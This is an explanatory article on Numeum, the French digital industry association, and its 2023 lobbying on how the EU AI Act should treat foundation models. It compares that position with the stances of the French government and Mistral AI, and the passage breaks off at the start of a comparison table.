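# Numeum's position on general-purpose AI and foundation models in the EU AI Act

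## Numeum and the EU's plan to regulate general-purpose AI

Numeum is the main trade association of the French digital industry. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, Numeum argued that the law should regulate high-risk uses of AI. It opposed placing obligations on the large, adaptable models behind products such as ChatGPT solely because of their type. The EU did not follow this advice. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since August 2024, places duties on the developers of such models, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

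A *foundation model* is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that other firms can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament put the term into its version of the law in June 2023. The adopted law uses the term *general-purpose AI model* (GPAI model), meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that firms can build into many systems. The two terms largely overlap. A *general-purpose AI system* is closer to a finished product. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), it may combine a model with ordinary software and a user interface. GPT-4, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built on it. Much of the dispute was over whether the law should regulate models at all, or only systems and their uses.

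### The association

Two associations, Syntec Numérique and TECH IN France, merged to form Numeum on 18 June 2021. In its founding press release, Numeum (2021) reported 2,300 member companies, divided into two colleges, one for IT services companies and technology consultancies and the other for software publishers and platforms. The presidents of the two associations, Godefroy de Bentzmann and Pierre-Marie Lehucher, became co-presidents. France was about to assume the presidency of the Council of the EU, and the founders wanted a stronger presence in Brussels.

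According to Numeum (2022), a second merger, with an association of small digital firms, brought its membership to 2,500 companies. In a press release of 5 July, *AI France Summit 2023* (2023), Numeum claimed over 2,500 members with 85% of the sector's revenue in France. Both figures are its own, and it had given the same 85% in 2021, before the small firms joined. According to Numeum's *Rapport d’activité 2023* (2024), 90% of members were start-ups or small or medium-sized firms, so a small number of large companies presumably accounts for most of the revenue.

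Numeum's leadership changed as the AI Act was entering its last stage. Michel Combot became executive director (*délégué général*) in May 2023. Numeum (2023) introduced him as a former head of the French telecoms federation who had also spent nearly 18 years in public service, partly at the telecoms regulator. In June the board elected Véronique Torner president for three years. Torner, an entrepreneur and executive of the IT group Smile, had been the association's vice-president for responsible digital technology. Numeum (2023) announced the French regions, skills and responsible digital technology as the priorities for her term. A vice-president, Thibault de Tersant of the software company Dassault Systèmes, took charge of European affairs.

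Large American companies belonged to Numeum. Its list of board members for 2023 included executives of Microsoft, IBM France and Oracle France, alongside French groups such as Capgemini and Sopra Steria. The 2022 list, in an activity report by Numeum (2023), also included Red Hat France and Salesforce. Microsoft's seat is the most relevant here because the company was the largest investor in OpenAI, which developed GPT-4. Google, Amazon and Meta appear on neither list, and Mistral AI, a Paris model developer founded in 2023, is not on the 2023 list. But a company can be a member without a board seat, so it is unknown whether any of these four belonged to Numeum in 2023.

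Numeum's members had differing interests, so the association's position cannot be inferred from its American board members alone. Most IT services firms and software publishers buy or adapt models rather than train them. Requiring developers to document their models burdens the developers, but it may well help a small publisher that has to build a compliant product on top of those models.

Numeum was a small lobby in Brussels. LobbyFacts' *Numeum*, a data card based on the EU's register of lobbyists, puts its lobbying costs for 2022 between €50,000 and €99,999 and its lobbying staff at one full-time post. Its size helps to explain why it often acted with others. Numeum said it worked closely on the AI Act with Bitkom, its German counterpart, and with DIGITALEUROPE, the European federation of such associations. Combot also sat on DIGITALEUROPE's board, according to CNIL (2024), the French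 data protection authority, which hired him from Numeum. These allies also published papers without Numeum, and a view found only in one of those papers is not evidence of what Numeum thought.

### A product-safety law meets a model without a purpose

The European Commission modelled the AI Act on EU product-safety law, under which the manufacturer of a lift or a toy checks the product against set requirements before selling it and remains responsible for it afterwards. Numeum likewise described the proposal as a conformity framework for products on the market that also protects fundamental rights.

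How much the maker of an AI system has to do depends on what the system is for. The proposal sorted uses into four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The law bans the use outright. Social scoring of citizens by public authorities is the usual example.
- **High risk.** The use is lawful, but the provider must first meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Software that screens job applicants belongs here.
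- **Limited risk.** The main duty is openness: a chatbot's provider has to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and most other software carry no new duties.

Lawyers and lobbyists call this the risk-based approach. Numeum welcomed it in July 2023 and understood it to concern the risks of specific uses of AI.

This scheme assigns a system's risk level according to its intended purpose, the use for which its provider designs it. A tool for screening applicants has a clear purpose, but GPT-4 has either none or thousands, so it doesn't obviously belong at any one level.

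In an October 2023 paper, Bitkom illustrated the difficulty with two hypothetical firms that use the same foundation model, one to build a skin-cancer detector and the other to build a tool for handling job applications (Bitkom, 2023). The detector needs to take account of skin colour, which considerably affects the risk of skin cancer, but the recruitment tool must not. The model's developer does not know which product a customer will build, so it cannot say whether sensitivity to skin colour is a merit or a breach of fundamental rights. Bitkom concluded that meaningful regulation of the model in advance is impossible, and that the law should regulate concrete applications because that is where risks materialise.

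The example shows that a developer cannot complete a risk assessment for uses it does not know about, but it does not support so strong a conclusion. It does not apply to things that are the same whatever the customer builds, such as the model's training data, its scores on standard tests and its known failures. The customer often cannot find these out alone. The example also does not apply to dangers that come from a model's general abilities, such as its usefulness to someone planning a cyberattack, because no downstream firm will declare that as an intended purpose. Bitkom accepted part of this, since it wanted providers of general-purpose systems to give the firms that deploy them technical documentation and instructions for use.

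### From the Commission's silence to Article 28b

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not include general-purpose AI. Bitkom noted that the closest it came was recital 60, a paragraph of the preamble on the AI value chain. This chain runs from the model's developer, through the company that builds a product on the model, to the organisation that uses the product. The recital called on suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the firms further down the chain. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

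The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took up the gap under three successive six-month presidencies, whose proposals Taylor Wessing traced. Slovenia added an Article 52a, under which obligations applied to general-purpose AI only when someone marketed or used it for a specific application that the law covered. This approach regulated the technology purely by use and was close to what Numeum would ask for in 2023. France, which held the presidency in the first half of 2022, instead placed certain obligations on general-purpose AI that might serve as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The Czech presidency proposed that such AI should meet all the obligations of high-risk systems.

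The Council's December 2022 position was milder than that. It extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways, but with two large qualifications, which Bitkom set out. First, the requirements would apply only to the extent that the Commission later specified in an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, after consultation and a detailed impact assessment, so nobody could tell in December 2022 what a provider would actually have to do. Second, a provider could avoid the requirements entirely by excluding all high-risk uses in the system's instructions, though doing so meant giving up customers in fields such as medicine and recruitment, at least on paper.

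OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, at the end of November, and the argument grew much hotter. When the European Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023 it turned from systems to the models underneath, in a new Article 28b. This article bound the provider of any foundation model, regardless of the risk category of its eventual uses. By Bitkom's summary, the provider would have had to:

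- analyse, monitor and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- govern its training data so as to limit bias;
- evaluate the model throughout its life for performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity;
- cut its use of energy and resources, and make that use measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions for firms downstream, and hold the documentation for the authorities for ten years;
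- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI models, which produce text, images or other content, also had to build in safeguards against illegal content, meet the law's transparency rules, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Bitkom rejected the whole approach, but its skin-colour argument applies only to part of the list. The argument is strong against the duties on risk and data bias, which Bitkom singled out as impossible to fulfil without knowing what a model will be used for. A developer can register a model, document it or measure its electricity consumption without knowing this. Bitkom objected to the energy and copyright items on the separate ground that they do not belong in a law about product safety.

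### The Spanish tiers and the December deadline

The Parliament and the Council then had to agree on a single text. The EU does this in *trilogues*, closed negotiations in which representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out the final wording of a law. Spain negotiated for the member states because it held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023. It had to reconcile widely different positions. The Parliament wanted to impose duties on every foundation model, while the Council's text dealt with AI systems and let their providers opt out.

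Before the fourth trilogue, on 24 October 2023, the Spanish presidency circulated a compromise with three tiers. A detailed account comes from critics of the plan, in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that this association of the European AI sector issued together with the AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. The tiers were these:

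1. **All foundation models.** Providers would document the model and its training, test the model against benchmarks, and record the results of internal red-teaming, in which a developer's own staff try to make the model misbehave.
2. **"Very capable" foundation models.** The presidency meant to identify these by the computing power spent on training, in floating point operations (FLOPs). Their providers would also have to submit to red-teaming by vetted outside testers.
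3. **General-purpose AI systems in very wide use.** Here the test was the number of registered business or retail users. The forum's summary gives this threshold without saying which duties went with it.

Taylor Wessing reported that a draft text presented by the presidency on 5 November added some detail. All providers of foundation models would have to show that they complied with copyright law. Those with the most powerful models would also have to enter them in the EU's public database, assess systemic risks (risks on the scale of society) and accept audits. A provider that licensed a general-purpose system to a firm for a high-risk purpose would have to specify the possible high-risk uses and give the firm the information it needed to comply, regardless of how many users the system had.

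The tiers appealed as much for political reasons as for technical ones. The heavier duties would fall mainly on the leading developers, most of them outside Europe, and the Parliament could give up uniform rules for all foundation models without leaving the biggest unregulated. The weak point was the line between the tiers. The European AI Forum accepted tiers in principle but denied that computing power is related to risk or even to capability, and warned that any fixed number would soon be out of date and easy to evade. The point about capability is overstated, since developers had been getting better models from more computation for years. The objection to a fixed number is stronger, because better training methods let later models match earlier ones with less computation. The forum instead proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for all developers, with outside testing and audits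 only for those who kept their models closed.

The Council and the Parliament also disagreed about who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do it in secondary legislation within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Taylor Wessing noted that the Parliament thought the decision too important to delegate and wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

Some governments opposed including foundation models in the law at all. In its October paper, Bitkom welcomed an informal paper by France, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland, along with a statement by the German government, and interpreted both as attempts to remove these models from the Act. Agreement on the tiers still seemed close after the meeting of 24 October.

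The negotiators had little time to reach a deal. The next trilogue, planned as the last, was due on 6 December. Belgium would take over the Council presidency in January 2024, and Europeans would elect a new Parliament in June. After a political deal, EU lawyers would still have to finalise the text and both institutions would have to vote on it, and the sitting Parliament would stop work well before the election. If the negotiators missed December, the law faced a long delay and might fail. This gave any large member state that still objected in November considerable leverage, and Numeum made its case against regulating the models during these weeks.

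## What Numeum asked for in 2023 and why

Numeum set out its case in five short documents during 2023. Two were joint letters with Bitkom. Philippe Tavernier, then Numeum's executive director, signed the first, Bitkom and Numeum's *Progress on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Numeum published it on 3 March with a web notice to the Council and the Parliament, *AI Act* (2023). Michel Combot, by then executive director, signed the second in October, Bitkom and Numeum's *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotiations* (2023). On 23 November, 33 associations issued a joint statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), which Combot signed for Numeum. Numeum alone wrote the other two, a press release of 5 July on its AI France Summit and a declaration of 27 November on copyright, Numeum's *Intelligence artificielle*. By signing the joint texts,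 Numeum endorsed their content, though it may not have chosen every phrase.

### From exclusion to transparency

In March, Numeum and Bitkom objected to having general-purpose AI in the law's scope at all. The Parliament was still working out its position, and one proposal would have added generative AI to Annex III, the law's list of high-risk uses. Numeum and Bitkom replied that general-purpose systems could hardly meet every high-risk requirement, and that trying to make them comply would not reduce risk. But if the law did cover general-purpose AI, they wrote, the provisions should be about developers sharing information with their customers.

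The July press release came three weeks after the Parliament adopted Article 28b, its set of duties for every foundation model. Numeum wrote that the AI Act worried many French companies and that its weaknesses needed correcting, but did not mention foundation models. It was more concerned with a possible French law on generative AI. It argued that such a law would add a layer of rules while the EU was still negotiating its own, split the single market, and burden firms in France more than their competitors elsewhere. Numeum called regulation necessary for trust in the technology and considered the EU the right level for it.

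By October, an option left open in March had become Numeum's main request. Bitkom and Numeum wrote that if legislators wanted to regulate general-purpose systems, they should do so only when the systems were used in a high-risk scenario, and should focus on the exchange of information. Numeum changed its position again on 23 November, when it and the other signatories of the DIGITALEUROPE statement supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency.

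This last position is hard to reconcile with the October letter. A transparency duty on every foundation model applies regardless of how the model is used, and Numeum had rejected such requirements a month earlier. None of the documents explains the change. The most likely reason is that the Parliament was insisting on duties for models, so light duties were the best outcome available. Numeum had not changed its preference. In its own declaration four days later, it repeated that only high-risk uses should face strict requirements, and it called the obligations on general-purpose systems and foundation models excessive.

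In their October letter, Bitkom and Numeum asked for "only higher-risk models in scope" for foundation models and generative AI, but this is weak evidence that Numeum accepted a tier for the most capable models. Taken literally, the phrase implies that some models are riskier than others and that the law may single them out, which is close to the Spanish presidency's tiers. However, two sentences later the associations rejected any requirements on foundation models "per se", and further down they recommended regulating general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. The phrase fits these positions if "higher-risk models" is shorthand for models in high-risk uses. In November, Numeum also signed a statement against a tier for the most capable models.

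### Risk in the use, and a technology too new for rules

Bitkom and Numeum wrote in both of their letters to legislators that a "risk only arises in a specific use case", and not from an AI system's general function. This is their main argument, and most of the others depend on it. For example, a model that ranks job applicants can also write birthday poems, but only the first use threatens anyone's rights. By this reasoning, a risk-based law should attach its duties to that use. In March, Bitkom and Numeum went further and argued that even the list of high-risk uses was too coarse. They wanted a case-by-case check that would exempt a listed system if it posed no real risk.

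Part of this has independent support. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence on AI and fundamental rights for the Commission and concluded that the risks depend heavily on context and specific use. That is a weaker claim than saying they depend only on these, and the study found that safety risks can also emerge during design and development.

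Numeum did not apply the principle consistently either. In the October letter, it also asked legislators to narrow the definition of AI to systems that learn from data, arguing that older, rule-based software presents none of the real risks of modern AI. That argument judges risk by technology regardless of use, yet a recruitment program with hand-written rules can also discriminate. If learning systems are riskier as a class, as Numeum believed, some of the risk comes from how a system works, which makes it harder to deny that a model could carry risk before anyone applies it.

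In October 2023 Bitkom and Numeum also thought it was "far too early" for rules specific to foundation models, because most companies were still experimenting with the models. Legislators who write rules before they know how people will use a technology may well miss the real problems. That is a reason to wait, or to write rules that are easy to revise, but it weakens as the technology spreads. If the argument from use is right, by contrast, models should stay unregulated no matter how familiar they become.

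Ignorance about risks can also be a reason for testing. More than 100 business leaders, researchers and others made the point about timing in an open letter after the Parliament's vote, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde* (2023). They complained that "we know very little about the real risks" of generative AI and asked for broad principles instead of detailed rules. But they also wrote that a requirement to test new models for safety before release "must be enforced". Numeum did not ask for such tests in its 2023 documents. It did not sign the letter, but the chief executives of Capgemini and Dassault Systèmes did, and both companies had executives on Numeum's board.

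### A recruitment tool on another company's model

Suppose a firm of 50 people, here called the toolmaker, licenses a large language model from a developer, builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and sells it to employers. CNIL's *Règlement IA* (2026), a chart of the Act's risk levels, lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, so the toolmaker is the provider of a high-risk system.

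Numeum's two letters with Bitkom indicate how the work would be divided in such a case, though Numeum never drafted legal text for it. The toolmaker, as final provider, would have to make the product comply, and the developer would have to give it the information it needs to do so. Within the limits of the law, the two could divide everything else by contract. Numeum wanted responsibilities to fall on whoever was best placed to ensure compliance.

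The Parliament's version, in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), leaves the toolmaker's duties in place and adds duties for the developer.

| Task | Numeum's scheme | Parliament's text |
|---|---|---|
| Look for foreseeable risks in the model before release | No duty in law; a contract may require it | Developer, who also documents the risks it cannot remove |
| Check the model's training data for bias | No separate duty on the developer | Developer |
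| Document the model | Developer, as far as the toolmaker needs this to comply | Developer, who keeps the file for ten years |
| Test how accurately and fairly the tool ranks applicants | Toolmaker | Toolmaker |
| Document the tool and put it through the required checks before sale | Toolmaker | Toolmaker |
| Divide other responsibilities | The two firms, by contract | The two firms, by written agreement, with protection for small firms |

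Under the Parliament's Article 28, a developer whose model went directly into a high-risk system had to give the new provider technical documentation, any other information the provider could reasonably expect, and technical access or other assistance. The two firms had to specify the details in writing, and the Commission was to publish optional model contract terms. Article 28a protected small firms and start-ups from unfair terms that a supplier had imposed on them. A term was unfair if, for example, it excluded the supplier's liability for gross negligence or let the supplier alone decide whether its documentation met the contract. The supplier had to prove that it had not imposed the term.

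Numeum asked for contractual freedom and did not mention such protection. This may matter little when both companies are large. But a 50-person firm that rents access to a leading model presumably has to accept the developer's standard terms or go without, so the developer mostly decides how responsibilities are allocated.

### Faults that begin in the model

The tool might rank women below equally qualified men for engineering jobs because the model learned this pattern from its training data. The toolmaker can discover the bias by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and can try to correct the results with different instructions or a filter. But it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and it may miss a fault that appears only in rare cases.

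The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized digital firms, opposed schemes like Numeum's because of this problem. Its paper *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* listed the high-risk requirements that a small firm could not meet alone. The firm has no access to the source data, cannot write full technical documentation, cannot build accuracy and robustness into a model that someone else trained, and cannot guarantee that the developer managed risk and quality properly. The alliance concluded that small firms would have to rely on the developer's good faith, and it wanted developers to make their models conform as far as possible before selling them. When France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation for models in November, the alliance warned that this would shift the responsibility to downstream firms, according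 to the German broadcaster DW.

Numeum and the alliance both have many small firms as members, but they reached opposite conclusions. Numeum feared that rules for models would slow innovation and raise costs, while the alliance feared that small firms would suffer without them. On the recruitment tool, the alliance has the stronger argument. The toolmaker would have kept all its duties under Article 28b, but the article would have given it material it needs to perform them.

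Fourteen AI specialists made a broader objection in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023), published in *Le Monde* on 27 November, the day of Numeum's copyright declaration. They wrote that foundation models are notoriously unreliable and that even their designers do not understand exactly how they work. In their view, putting almost the whole burden on the firms that build products was unfair and bad for European industry. They also named dangers not tied to any particular product, such as floods of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity incidents.

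The industry had a reply to the first part of this argument. Bitkom and Numeum accepted in March that developers have "responsibilities regarding the provision of necessary information", so they were not proposing to leave the toolmaker uninformed. The toolmaker may be able to comply if the developer discloses what it knows about bias and is contractually obliged to help fix it. The final test has to happen downstream in any case, because a model that passes general tests for bias can still produce a biased ranking when combined with a particular set of job descriptions.

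That reply is valid but limited, because a developer can pass on only what it has found out. A duty to share test results is worth little if nobody has to run the tests. The two positions are closer on this point than the rhetoric of 2023 suggests. Numeum left "necessary information" undefined, but if it had defined the term to include the results of specified tests, it would have conceded a good part of Article 28b. An information duty along the value chain does nothing about dangers that belong to no particular product, and Numeum's documents propose nothing else to address them.

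### Can anyone measure a "very capable" model?

The Spanish presidency's tiers could have limited the heavier duties to a few developers. Numeum and the other signatories of the DIGITALEUROPE statement rejected them, arguing that the concept of "very capable" or "high-impact" models "cannot be measured and is not future proof".

In *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance and favoured binding rules, proposed training computation as a practical advance indicator of a model's risk. Developers can calculate the amount of computation from the chips they use and how long they run them. No single number measures what a model can do, let alone its effect on society, but an inexact indicator can still be useful.

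Where to set the threshold was still a fair question. According to The Future Society, the thresholds under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 floating point operations, a 100,000-fold difference. The organisation counted ten private-sector models above 10^24 operations, from six companies, and only two above 10^25. A tier could therefore include many developers or almost none, depending on a choice that had little evidence behind it. This supports the signatories' doubts about any fixed threshold, but it doesn't show that a threshold is impossible to apply.

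### The €300,000 compliance figure

To support their case, the 33 associations wrote that, according to the Commission's own data, a firm of 50 employees could face compliance costs of "well over €300,000" to put a single AI-enabled product on the market. They cited page 153 of the 2021 study by Renda and colleagues. Consultants wrote the study for the Commission, and it carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views.

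On that page, the first-year estimate for a firm of 50 without a quality management system (internal procedures for controlling how products are designed and checked) is €216,000 to €319,000. On the next page, the estimate for a firm that already has such a system is €159,000 to €202,000. So the associations took the top of the higher range and added "well over". In their defence, the study separately estimates the cost of meeting the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on training data and human oversight. A firm that met none of these beforehand would pay more than the figure on page 153.

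The more serious omission is that the costs apply only to high-risk systems. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, had already objected to a similar use of its numbers in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It pointed out that only providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, and that the study assumed 10% of AI systems would bear the main compliance costs. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the estimates for small companies came from the medical devices sector and that a firm building its quality system from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case". The second claim may go too far, since a young software company could easily lack such a system. But "one single AI-enabled product" suggests any product with AI in it, including a spam filter, whose maker would not have to pay these costs.

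The study also predates the proposals on foundation models, so its figure cannot show what regulating them would cost. The toolmaker in the recruitment example would face these costs under Numeum's own scheme because it sells a high-risk system. If anything, the figure strengthens the case for making developers do some of the compliance work.

In December 2023, after the associations had published their statement, The Future Society roughly estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b. Evaluations, documentation and quality management would cost about €824,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34% of an investment of some €61 million. For GPT-4 the share was 0.22%. These percentages somewhat understate the burden, because the investment includes chips that a developer might rent instead of buying and a year of salaries based on OpenAI's spending. Against hardware and energy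 alone, the share for the smaller model would be about 4%. Article 28b also set no minimum model size, and the estimate does not cover the many even smaller models for which a fixed cost of several hundred thousand euros could be an obstacle. The associations' fear that Europe might regulate its new developers "out of existence" was therefore more plausible for small developers than for the leading ones.

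### Copyright in a product-safety law

Numeum's fullest argument was about copyright, a narrower subject. In October it wrote with Bitkom that copyright, like the rule of law and environmental protection, did not belong in the AI Act because the Act regulates product safety. It devoted the declaration of 27 November, nine days before the planned final trilogue, almost entirely to copyright.

Numeum argued that EU law already covered the use of copyrighted works to train AI. The 2019 copyright directive, which France transposed in 2021, lets developers mine text and data for purposes such as training algorithms, but allows rightsholders to opt out. Many had recently done so, and Numeum took this as proof that the system worked. It asked legislators to let the directive take effect before adding to it. It also objected that nobody had studied the impact of new copyright rules, and that negotiators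 could not settle such a complex question in a few days. It warned that hasty rules would hurt small AI firms first. Numeum said it was not opposed in principle, and called on the cultural sector, public authorities and AI companies to work out a consensus outside the negotiations.

Numeum's complaint about procedure is more convincing than its appeal to product safety. The Commission's 2021 study dealt with requirements for AI systems, so it could not show how a copyright rule would affect model developers, and the December deadline left little time for a new assessment. The appeal to product safety is weaker because Numeum itself had described the Act in March as a law at the intersection of product compliance and fundamental rights.

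Opt-outs show that rightsholders know about the right, but not that developers respect their choice. Rightsholders can hardly check this without knowing what went into the training data, and the public summary required by the Parliament's Article 28b would have helped. Under the article, this duty was "without prejudice" to copyright legislation, so it would not have changed what developers may lawfully copy. Numeum's label for the project, an "AI Copyright Act", fits this duty poorly. It fits the Spanish draft of 5 November somewhat better, because that draft added a duty to show compliance with copyright law.

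Numeum did not name the provisions it opposed. If they included the public summary, Numeum was objecting to a transparency rule four days after it endorsed limiting regulation of foundation models to transparency.

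## How Numeum's position compared with those of the French government and Mistral AI

In November 2023 the French government, which unlike Numeum had a vote, took a position close to Numeum's. At a technical meeting between the Parliament and the Council on 10 November, France and Germany wanted the tiered rules for foundation models withdrawn. The Parliament's team walked out early because, according to Table.Media (2023), the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear negotiating mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the chance of success looked like 10% at most as the team left. Five days later Zenner put it at 50%.

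The two governments argued that the rules would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral AI. France had taken a different position in 2022, when it held the Council presidency and proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk uses. Taylor Wessing attributed the change to pressure from national AI companies. The Parliament's Article 28b did go much further than France's 2022 text, but by November 2023 the Parliament had already given up uniform rules, and France still opposed the tiered ones.

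President Emmanuel Macron told a start-up event on 17 November that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to an AFP report published by Firstpost, *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). Two days earlier, Le Grip, a deputy from Macron's party, had made a similar case to the National Assembly's European affairs committee, arguing that rules for foundation models should rest on proven risks and that heavy constraints so early in the value chain could keep a European industry from emerging (*L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle*, 2023). Manuel Bompard, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, objected that this put flexibility for companies ahead of the protection of rights.

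### What "mandatory self-regulation" meant

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), an informal negotiating paper by France, Germany and Italy, set out the alternative on 18 November. The three governments wrote that the risks lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology. They accepted legal rules for general-purpose AI systems but wanted codes of conduct for the underlying models. Fortune (2023) noted that, in practice, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

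The mandatory part was a *model card*, a data sheet in which every developer of a foundation model would describe how the model works, what it can do and where it fails. The governments gave examples from existing industry practice, such as the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. A new AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke its code of conduct to this body, which would publish suspected violations.

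The governments proposed no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke their transparency commitments during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could set up a system of sanctions after an impact assessment. Any fines would therefore have required a further political decision, and probably an amendment to the law. The governments did not say how long the observation period would last.

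Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule can be mandatory without enforcement, and described the plan as lofty principles that nobody outside the company would check. The second point is too strong, since the governance body could have checked the cards, and bad publicity matters to a company that sells models to banks or hospitals. The main weakness was that the governments offered bias studies and red-teaming only as examples of what the cards could contain and set no standard for either, so the toolmaker in the recruitment example might have received a card without useful test results.

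### From deadlock to French acceptance

France, Germany and Italy could not impose their plan, but they needed only one more government to block a text in the Council. The Council adopts such laws by a qualified majority of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, and the three countries have nearly half the population. The Parliament rejected their paper.

On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that used the instruments the three governments had proposed but kept the tiers they opposed. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All providers would have to write model cards, and those whose models posed a systemic risk would have additional monitoring duties. Systemic risk would at first be measured by computing power. Codes of practice would set out the details. Taylor Wessing noted that the text did not mention sanctions.

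A meeting on 27 November made no progress. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct if it came with basic legal duties, such as giving technical information to downstream firms. For models with systemic risk, they also wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact. The presidency refused to go beyond codes of conduct.

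A day later, however, the presidency asked the member states' ambassadors to accept rather more. Its note, Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), described the obligations as "very limited", but the attached draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to:

- evaluate the model and document its training and testing;
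- give firms downstream the information they needed to comply with the law;
- adopt a policy to respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content;
- mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software could detect them as artificial.

Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A provider could show compliance by following a Commission-approved code or by other adequate means. The codes, which had replaced legal duties in the joint paper, were now a way of meeting them.

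A model would be placed in the upper tier if its training used more than 10^26 floating point operations or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The first threshold probably covered no model then on the market, based on The Future Society's count of large models. The second could have covered a popular model of any size. The presidency also asked governments whether they would exempt open-source models without systemic risk. This mattered to Mistral, which began by releasing a model that anyone could download and modify.

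The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December. Speaking in Toulouse on 11 December, Macron remained critical, calling the planned rules "not a good idea" and a danger to Europe's competitiveness, according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). Over the following weeks, France and Germany pressed for lighter requirements on the most powerful systems. Germany dropped its objections on 30 January 2024, France followed, and the ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February.

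France gained little by holding out. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France obtained regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and, on copyright, a mention of business secrecy in a recital. The definition of models with systemic risk stayed the same. The economy ministry said France had come round "because we have been heard". That description fits November, when model cards and codes entered the negotiations, better than January.

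### Mistral's argument and its access to government

In a November 2023 statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued against regulating models by comparing them to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, he argued, but governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks instead of regulating C. Mensch regarded a language model as a more abstract tool for programming computers, and saw nothing in its behaviour that justified treating it differently.

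The comparison with C supports the argument that a developer should not answer for everything its customers do, but it applies less well to faults in the model itself. A program in C does what its author wrote, whereas the recruitment tool could inherit a bias from its model that the toolmaker did not write into it. Someone writing malware in C also has to know how to write it, while a language model can supply skills that the user lacks.

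Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022, made a related argument under oath in 2026. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), the record of his hearing before a parliamentary inquiry, he said that the law does not regulate hammers but does forbid hitting people with them. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. O was willing to accept very strong duties for risky uses and for companies with so many users that the market depends on them, but he objected to rules triggered by the computing power used for training. On that view, the presidency's threshold of 10,000 business users was easier to defend than its threshold of 10^26 operations.

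O also told the inquiry that these views had not changed since O left government, and that the provisions in dispute had appeared only in September 2023. That date is roughly right for the computing tiers, but the wider dispute over foundation models began earlier. The Parliament adopted Article 28b in June, and O helped to initiate the business leaders' open letter against it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, O told a conference in New York in 2022, while still a minister, that "we need more regulation", even if that meant diverging from the United States. This seems at odds with O's later campaign, but the remark was about regulation in general and does not prove that O changed position on models.

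Mistral had remarkable access to senior officials for a company of its size and age. Mensch and two colleagues founded it on 28 April 2023. In June, Mensch shared a stage with Macron at the VivaTech trade fair, where the president promised to "invest like crazy" in AI (Vanham, 2023). Just over two months after the company was founded, its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department. Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote of saying something one week and seeing the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next. His post shows that start-ups could influence the president, though Polu did not say that this happened with the AI Act.

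O worked as Mistral's public affairs adviser until February 2024. He and Mensch sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI, alongside people from Google, Meta and Dassault Systèmes. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues, and that his dual role drew criticism in the Senate. It reported no finding that he broke the ban.

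### The three positions compared

Numeum, the French government and Mistral all wanted the law to focus on how AI is used, but they differed on what, if anything, it should require of model developers.

| Issue | Numeum | French government | Mistral AI |
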